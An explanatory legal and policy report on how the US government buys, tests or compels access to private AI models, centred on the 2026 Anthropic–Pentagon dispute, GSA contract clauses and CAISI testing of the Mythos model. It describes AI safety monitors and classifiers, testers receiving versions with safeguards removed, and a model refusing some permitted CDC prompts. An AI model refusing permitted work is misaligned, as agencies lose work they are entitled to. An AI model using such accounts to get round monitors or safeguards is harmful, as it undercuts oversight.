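# Government procurement and compulsion of AI companies: the legal limits on access to private AI models

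## The ways a government can gain access to a private AI model

Government access to private AI models involves procurement law, emergency powers and constitutional limits. Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and decide who may use them, for which purposes and at what price. Governments want these models for work ranging from office administration to intelligence analysis and military planning. They usually get access by signing a contract with the company. If the two sides cannot agree, a government may find another supplier or turn to powers that legislators wrote for wartime factories or hostile foreign suppliers.

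In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department responded by shutting the company out of its systems. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said it had found no precedent that shed much light on the questions before it. It later ruled for the government under one statute, a month after a trial court in California had ruled for Anthropic under a similar one.

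### What a government might ask for

A government's demands on an AI developer range from buying its services as an ordinary customer to taking control of the company. This section distinguishes six kinds of demand, because a legal power that covers one may not cover the next.

1. Ordinary use: the agency uses the model as any customer does, on the developer's terms and in its turn.
2. Priority use: the developer serves the agency ahead of other customers, which matters when computing capacity is short.
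3. Use without the usage policy: a usage policy is the set of contract terms in which a developer lists what customers may not do with its model. The agency gets the same model with those terms removed, typically through an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits.
4. A retrained model: the developer produces a version without some or all of its trained-in restrictions, meaning tendencies to refuse certain tasks that come from training and not from a contract.
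5. A copy of the weights: the weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever holds a copy and enough computers can run it. The agency keeps its own copy and can run or alter it without the developer.
6. Control of the company: the state decides what the developer trains, whom it serves and on what terms.

Each demand burdens the developer differently. Priority use takes up its time and capacity but doesn't change its terms. Removing the usage policy requires changing only a document, whereas retraining requires the company's engineers to make something new. Handing over the weights takes little work, but the developer loses control of its most valuable property.

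A government that took a copy of the weights and lost the developer's cooperation would also soon have an outdated model, unless it could train successors itself. In its strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that the military could not work with models "months or years old". For a buyer that always wants the newest model, the fifth demand may therefore be less useful than the third.

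### What a government can do to get it

The means form a separate list. They differ in what the government does and in how much choice they leave the company.

| Means | What the government does | What choice the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Signs a contract on terms that both sides accept | It may decline |
| Bargain | Uses its weight as a customer, or the threat of a harsher step, to change the terms | It may decline and bear the consequences |
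| Exclude | Bars the company's products from government systems, and sometimes from contractors' work for the government | It keeps its model and loses the business |
| Order | Commands the company to supply goods or services, for payment | It must comply unless the order is unlawful |
| Seize | Takes possession or use of property, such as weights or a data centre, without consent | It can claim compensation or challenge the seizure in court |
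| Own | Acquires shares or the whole company, by agreement or under a statute | It may decline a purchase, but not a lawful compulsory acquisition |

Unlike the other methods, exclusion ends access, so it can help a government gain access only as a threat, either to the company concerned or to others watching. The usual American instrument is a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Two statutes authorize such designations. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national security systems because of what an "adversary" might do. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power but defines the risk to include what "any person" might do.

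The main statute for orders is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and perform them before its other orders. These are called priority orders or rated orders. If the government seizes or uses private property, which is called a taking, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay just compensation.

The items on the two lists do not correspond one to one. A government could buy anything on the first list, including the company itself, from a willing seller. If the seller is unwilling, the government needs a legal power that covers the specific demand. A power to have its orders filled first, for example, does not obviously let it rewrite a contract or have a model retrained.

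### How a model reaches a classified network

A government keeps a classified network separate from the public internet and opens it only to people with security clearances, so a developer cannot simply offer its ordinary web service there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described how Claude became available on such networks, based on facts that the government did not dispute.

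Before Anthropic could support classified projects, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude for the most demanding grades of unclassified cloud work.

In a deployment, Anthropic provides a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Before a new model goes into service, outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

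The model does not change once it is in service, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the existing one like ordinary software. The new model replaces the old one completely and goes through testing again.

The developer therefore influences a model almost entirely before delivery, and can do so again with each new version. In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. By the summer the government had retreated from its earlier claim that Anthropic had back-door access to deployed models. Its remaining technical worry was that the company might quietly change a model's behaviour before delivery.

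This kind of deployment resembles the fifth demand but gives the government less. The Pentagon can run the model where the developer cannot see it, but it still receives the model under contract terms and through other companies' platforms, and it depends on the developer for the next model. A government with its own copy of the weights would not need those companies and could try to modify the model itself.

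### Contractual limits and trained-in restrictions

Commercial versions of Claude have three layers of protection: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, separate safeguards that watch for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. These protections change when the model moves to government systems. On Claude Gov, the equivalent monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

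Anthropic wrote a looser policy for Pentagon work than for the public. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot technically enforce it or directly see what the Pentagon does. An analyst who used Claude Gov for a forbidden kind of surveillance would put the Pentagon or its contractor in breach of an agreement, but the policy itself would not stop the model from answering.

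A model may refuse a request that the customer's contract permits, because restrictions trained into the model apply regardless of the contract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Changing the agency's legal rights would not have solved this. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to enable suitable use of the model.

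An "any lawful use" clause meets the third demand but leaves the fourth unresolved. Hegseth addressed both in his January memorandum. He required the clause and wrote that the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, which is a complaint about how developers train them. A developer can drop a usage policy by signing a contract, but it must train the model further and test it again to remove a restriction learned in training.

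The distinction may also not hold in practice, since a developer might train a model to refuse what its contract forbids. That possibility mattered to the appeals court in September, when Judge Gregory Katsas found Anthropic "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

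### Legal authority and court review

A US agency needs authority from a statute or the Constitution for each step it takes. That authority is broad for ordinary purchasing, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Harsher steps have conditions. Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, for example, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress.

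Courts can check whether an agency has stayed within its authority. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, a judge may set aside a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. The challenger has to persuade the court, and judges commonly defer to the executive on national security. Congress requires challenges to exclusions under Section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, but Anthropic could bring its Section 3252 case in an ordinary trial court, so one dispute was before two courts at once.

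### Chronology of the 2026 dispute

- July 2025: the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks over a new deployment, the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.
- January 9, 2026: in the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.
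- February 24: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.
- February 27: President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
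- March 3: Hegseth made formal determinations under Section 3252 and Section 4713. Notice under Section 4713 reached Anthropic the next day, and the determination itself on March 19. On March 5 the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- March 9: Anthropic sued in California and filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit.
- March 26: Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction against the February 27 directives and the Section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.
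- April 8: the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but sped up the schedule. As MeriTalk explained, the two orders together kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and left it free to work with other agencies.
- August 27: Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the Section 3252 designation.
- September 25: a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.
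- October 13: Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full court, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported.
- November 18: the government urged the full court to refuse. Foretek (2026) summarised its position as being that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions.

On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court had announced no decision by early December.

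## Buying access: contracts, licences and the "any lawful use" clause

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over the terms of a purchase. The Pentagon can buy a model in several ways, which differ in who writes the terms and whom they bind.

### How the Pentagon buys AI

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules that federal agencies share. An agency publishes what it needs, compares offers and signs a contract that includes many standard clauses. Part 12 of the FAR simplifies this process for products that companies already sell commercially and keeps the contract terms closer to those of ordinary business deals.

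Agencies can also order from catalogues of suppliers whose prices and terms the General Services Administration (GSA) has agreed in advance. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, the largest such catalogue, in August 2025. An agency can normally end a contract "for convenience", without proving fault, but it pays for the work done so far.

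The Pentagon can avoid most of these rules by using an "other transaction", an agreement that Congress exempted from the usual procurement statutes. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4022, it can pay for a prototype that is directly relevant to making military personnel or equipment more effective. The project must also meet one of several conditions, such as that a company that does little traditional defence work takes a significant part in it, or that private parties pay at least a third of the cost. The two sides negotiate most of the terms, including the licence. If the Pentagon chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to full production without another competition.

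The Pentagon also buys AI through other companies. A prime contractor, which holds the main government contract, may build a model into a larger product. Or a cloud provider may offer the model on a platform that already has security approval. FedScoop noted that AI developers worked with Microsoft and Amazon this way while waiting for their own approvals.

When an agency buys through an intermediary, the contracts change which party has made which promises. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defence work. If an official broke the policy, Anthropic's natural complaint would be against the partner. The partner would then have to raise the matter with its own customer, which it has little reason to do if it depends on defence business.

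### What a software licence gives the buyer

The Pentagon's ordinary rules for buying commercial software require officials to accept the licence that the seller customarily gives the public, unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet the users' needs. These rules are in section 227.7202 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds defence rules to the FAR.

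Licence terms that conflict with federal law often concern money. For instance, a commercial licence may make the customer responsible for unlimited legal costs, but an official who agreed to that would violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending commitments that Congress has not funded. A list of forbidden uses creates no such conflict, because an agency can promise not to use a product for a certain purpose, just as it can accept a limit on the number of users.

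Under the same DFARS section, the government has only the rights in commercial software that the licence grants. Officials cannot require a seller to give up more. If they need further rights, they must negotiate for them and list the agreed rights in the contract.

A buyer on these terms may run the AI model and use its answers, but gains no right to copy the weights, retrain the model or disregard the usage policy, even if the model is on the buyer's own servers. The exception for users' needs gives officials a reason to ask for different terms or choose another product, but it does not let them rewrite the licence if the seller refuses.

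### The 2025 agreement and the January memorandum

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was a prototype other transaction, so the DFARS defaults did not set its terms. Over two years, Anthropic was to help the department integrate and optimise AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, each worth up to $200 million, though it did not promise to spend that much.

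Anthropic's looser usage policy for defence work already contained the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare that later caused the dispute. The district court found no sign that officials saw these limits as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work while the limits were in force, and identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

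Under the DFARS, the seller's licence is the default and the Pentagon must bargain for anything more. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 reversed this by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract by July 8, so that the seller would have to bargain for any limit. The Department of War also made the speed at which a vendor can deliver new models a "primary procurement criterion", and gave the same weight to tests of a model's objectivity. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive requirements that did not come from a statute. The memorandum was one of three the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

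Hegseth was free to set these terms as conditions for future business, since the Pentagon can decline to buy a product whose licence it dislikes. It is less clear how a mandatory clause fits with the DFARS rule against requiring sellers to give up rights. The Pentagon could argue that a company that signs the contract has agreed to give up those rights, or it could formally depart from its own regulation. Neither would let it change an existing agreement without the other party's consent.

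### What each side offered and refused

The talks that began in autumn 2025 concerned GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's programme to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" of Claude for itself, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two limits.

From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used these emails in its account of the talks.

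Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The argument about warfare would weaken as models improved, but the concern about the law would remain even with a perfectly reliable model, because it is about what the government could do with one.

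In a January 15 email, Amodei presented the proposals as technical advice, writing that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's operational expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic also maintained that removing the two limits would contradict its values and erode its founding purpose.

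The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how it used the model. In a memorandum of March 2, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law" and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a meeting on December 4 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond the usage policy.

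The offer of exceptions may have made the disagreement worse. Under a fixed prohibition, Anthropic would have had no part in individual operations, because the answer would always have been the same. Exceptions allowed more flexibility, but an officer might have to wait for a company's permission during a crisis. The Pentagon's concern was reasonable to that extent, although it could have turned down the exceptions and kept the fixed rule.

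The distrust grew further after an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation, in a comment to a software supplier that supported the operation. According to Michael, the existing contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted that use. The record did not show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral, and it contained no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

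At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

Negotiations continued past the February 27 deadline that Hegseth set at the meeting. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." The court found it difficult to reconcile this email with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

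### The terms that other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's, while Amodei told Anthropic staff that its safety layer was "safety theater". The wording OpenAI published is a better guide to the agreement than either description.

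The main clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The agreement also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities. In intelligence work, the Pentagon may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of surveillance laws and orders.

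These limits resemble the two that Anthropic kept, but Anthropic's would apply even where the law allowed the use. Most of OpenAI's original wording restates duties that the Pentagon already had, so it would add a contractual remedy for breaching them but prohibit little that was lawful.

On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language that went beyond this. The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and both sides specified that the ban covered deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

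OpenAI relied on technical control as well as legal wording. It kept the model in the cloud, where it runs its own safety software and can update the classifiers (programs that detect prohibited activity). OpenAI employees with security clearances help the government use the system. The company also refused to supply models without safety training or to install any model on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone).

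This gives OpenAI more influence over daily use than Anthropic had with its fixed model, because OpenAI's safety software runs while officials use the system. In a March 2 memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during military operations. Three days earlier, the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI as a supplier, although OpenAI had a greater ability to do so. Hegseth had not called Anthropic's models unsafe or insecure at the February 24 meeting, so contract language seems to have mattered more to the Pentagon than technical control, at least in February.

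The terms other developers accepted are less well documented. Axios reported in February that xAI, which develops the Grok models, had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had accepted a similar standard for classified work. The agreement reportedly included a statement that the Pentagon should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, the statement may be more a shared intention than an enforceable limit.

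In June 2026 President Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on. It also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

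As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, including companies that are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. If applied strictly, the policy could also conflict with OpenAI's arrangement, because a developer that runs the safety software for a cloud model can stop the model from answering. OpenAI and the Pentagon could reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance on what the software may block and who approves changes to it.

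### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA proposed a similar rule for the contracts it manages. Its draft clause, published on March 6, 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would also have barred a system from refusing to produce answers because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

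GSA did not ask developers to retrain their models or alter their weights. This left a gap in the rule against refusals, because a model's training might still lead it to refuse a request. Those refusals could put the supplier in breach of contract, but the supplier would have no duty to change the weights, which would be the only reliable fix.

The draft would have applied well beyond AI developers. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gave the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses an AI supplier's model under standard terms it could not negotiate. The company would have been responsible for that supplier's compliance. Companies on the GSA schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

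After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a narrower draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reported that the draft removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The government would instead receive a licence for the purposes and work described in each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described the licence the same way and added that suppliers would not have to disclose model weights or source code.

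Lawyers interpreted the new draft differently. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) listed a "no refusals" requirement among the remaining obligations. Pullin and colleagues' account is more persuasive because they compared the two drafts provision by provision and identified the paragraph that replaced the old licence.

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It is a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its regulations for a whole category of contracts before completing a formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation after another round of public comment. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

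The clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor usually keeps the underlying model and the government gets a licence to use it. The government may suspend use of a model at any time, and contractors must give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful.

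Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms. The effect on usage policies depends on how broad the licence is. The broad licence in March would have overridden almost any limit on a lawful use. Under a licence tied to the work in a particular contract, a usage limit can survive if it does not obstruct that work. Civilian agencies therefore have a weaker version of what Hegseth demanded, although an agency could still write a broad purpose into an individual order.

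### Uses that the law has not yet addressed

An "any lawful use" clause incorporates the limits that legislators, courts and officials have already set. Its supporters can fairly argue that these people, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. A single legal standard is also easier for commanders to follow than a separate policy for each model. The clause works less well when a new technology makes a use practical before anyone with authority has decided whether to allow it.

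The contract terms lead to different results in such cases:

| Use | "Any lawful use" alone | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased data | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate |
| Gathering Americans' data unintentionally in a search for foreigners | Allowed within surveillance law | Depends on whether it amounts to mass surveillance | Probably allowed |
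| Letting a weapon select and attack targets without human approval | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |

Purchased data is a realistic test of the "any lawful use" clause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for such purchases.

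Suppose a Pentagon office bought location and browsing records for millions of Americans. A few years ago it would have needed many analysts to combine the records into individual profiles, and the cost of hiring them would have protected most people. A capable model could do much of the work cheaply. If the purchase was lawful and no rule restricted the analysis, a developer bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have no contractual grounds to object. Anthropic had this kind of case in mind when it argued that the law was out of date.

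OpenAI's original wording might not have helped either, because it limited monitoring only "as consistent with" existing authorities. The March addition is stronger because it names commercially acquired data, but it still depends on intention. An official who set out to track Americans would break the agreement, but one who accidentally swept in many Americans while searching for foreign suspects might not. Anthropic had raised that risk in the talks, warning that Claude might collect more than its user intended.

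The Pentagon also writes many of the rules on autonomous weapons itself, so a developer that agrees to any lawful use accepts rules that its customer can loosen after signing. No federal statute generally prohibits such weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. In his June memorandum, the president ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year.

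OpenAI maintains that its contract prevents this because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined that claim two days after OpenAI published its terms. The wording supports OpenAI only in part. The requirement to test and verify autonomous systems cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, but the separate ban on directing weapons has no date and applies where law or policy "requires human control". A court could easily read that as the policy in force at the time of use. Even if the contract did freeze the directive, that might help little, because the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment may not amount to human control.

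OpenAI's decision to keep its models in the cloud may be a firmer protection, because a weapon that must operate without a reliable connection cannot depend on a model in a data centre. But this would not exclude every form of autonomous attack, since a connected system could send information to the model and receive a choice of target in return. Protection would then depend largely on OpenAI's safety software and on whether the Pentagon let the company keep control of it.

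Developers would also have trouble enforcing any of these terms. A company that cannot see classified prompts may never learn of a breach. If it does, the standard FAR clause for commercial contracts requires it to keep performing while the two sides resolve the dispute. OpenAI has said it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon violated the terms, but an agency would probably deny the violation, and could keep using the model during the dispute if its contract contained the standard clause.

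## Access without a purchase: testing agreements, early access and reporting duties

A government without a contract can still learn about a developer's models by demanding reports, or by testing the models with the developer's permission. In 2026, some US agencies went further and worked with a new Anthropic model while the Pentagon was removing the company from its systems.

Government access to a model can mean inspecting it, by running tests to find out what it can do, or using it for an agency's own work, such as looking for flaws in software. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about use, so more inspection would not have settled their dispute. The distinction is less clear in cybersecurity, because a tester who has a model break into a real system may learn something that an attacker could exploit.

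### The 2023 reporting order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the Commerce Department on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No developer was known to have used that many at the time. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

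The government began enforcing the duty in January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. The Commerce Department therefore received results from tests that each developer had designed on its own. It gained no right to run the models or to stop their release.

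Biden relied on section 705, in Title VII of the DPA, which lets the government gather information from companies, rather than on the Act's better-known power to put defence orders first. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), section 705 is usually understood to let officials take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and property to find weak points in the supply chains that the country would need in a war.

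Supporters of Biden's 2023 order could argue that frontier models have military uses, so a record of who is building them and how well they guard the weights is information about the defence industry. But the order created a continuing reporting duty for commercial products that no defence programme had ordered, and its purpose included public safety in general. Ball and Frazier argue that Congress meant Title VII of the DPA mainly to help officials administer the rest of the Act, and that none of the Act's powers covers forcing a company to disclose a model to the government. The second argument is more convincing, but it does not defeat the order, which demanded reports and test results rather than models.

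No court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The rescission left Section 705 unchanged, so a later president could try the same approach.

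### Voluntary testing agreements

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

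CAISI's testers can examine a model before and after its public release. By May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of carrying it out. Officials from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

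During a test, the government may receive something close to the unrestricted model it has struggled to get by contract. A developer can allow this access for testing and still refuse it for operational use.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period of access before release, and no notice period or penalty for a developer that withdraws. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which parties often use when they don't intend to create enforceable duties. CAISI also has no permanent basis in statute, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. A developer could therefore probably withdraw without breaking the law, unless its agreement contains a stricter term. Its reputation might suffer, especially if criminals then used an untested model in a serious attack.

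Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also began in 2023 without statutory power to demand models. It tested Mythos, the Anthropic model that US agencies sought in 2026. Ball and Frazier report that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Britain's counterparts to the US National Security Agency (NSA) have said they got access to Mythos through the institute. A testing agreement can therefore also lead to access for intelligence agencies, which may want to do more than inspect the model.

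### Access to Mythos during the designation

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme it presented as defensive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of April 19 reported that about 40 organisations had access, of which Anthropic had named only 12. One of the unnamed organisations was the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

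The Section 4713 designation was in force at the time. Some continued use was to be expected during the Pentagon's 180-day phase-out, but Anthropic announced Mythos a month after the removal order, so the NSA's access is hard to explain as part of winding down old systems.

Other agencies had less success. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, but a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had been briefed on it but had no access. On April 14 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments that the White House budget office was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos. He did not promise access or give a date, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that senior technology officials were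 frustrated that they still had no White House guidance.

The NSA appears to have used Mythos as well as inspected it. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relayed a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff to use the model and adapt it to particular tasks. The reported purpose was offensive cyber operations, though it was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. Such use would not have broken either of Anthropic's two limits, since its policy for defence customers already permitted offensive cyber operations, but it went beyond Glasswing's defensive purpose.

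The government got early warning of what the model could do, the model itself, and help from the people who built it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. In return, Anthropic regained a channel to the White House. On April 17, Amodei met the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and sources told Axios that the next steps would concern departments other than the Pentagon.

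The arrangement also helped Anthropic in court. Judge Lin treated the talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain them. The government could have answered that an agency may need a tool from a supplier it distrusts and can use it under strict controls. But that answer would have been hard to reconcile with the Section 3252 designation, which required a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

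The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, partly because officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. If officials wanted to protect the government's share of that capacity, they were seeking a form of priority use without a contract or a priority order. The objection did not prevent wider access for long. Around the start of June, Anthropic was expanding access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

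### The 2026 early-access framework

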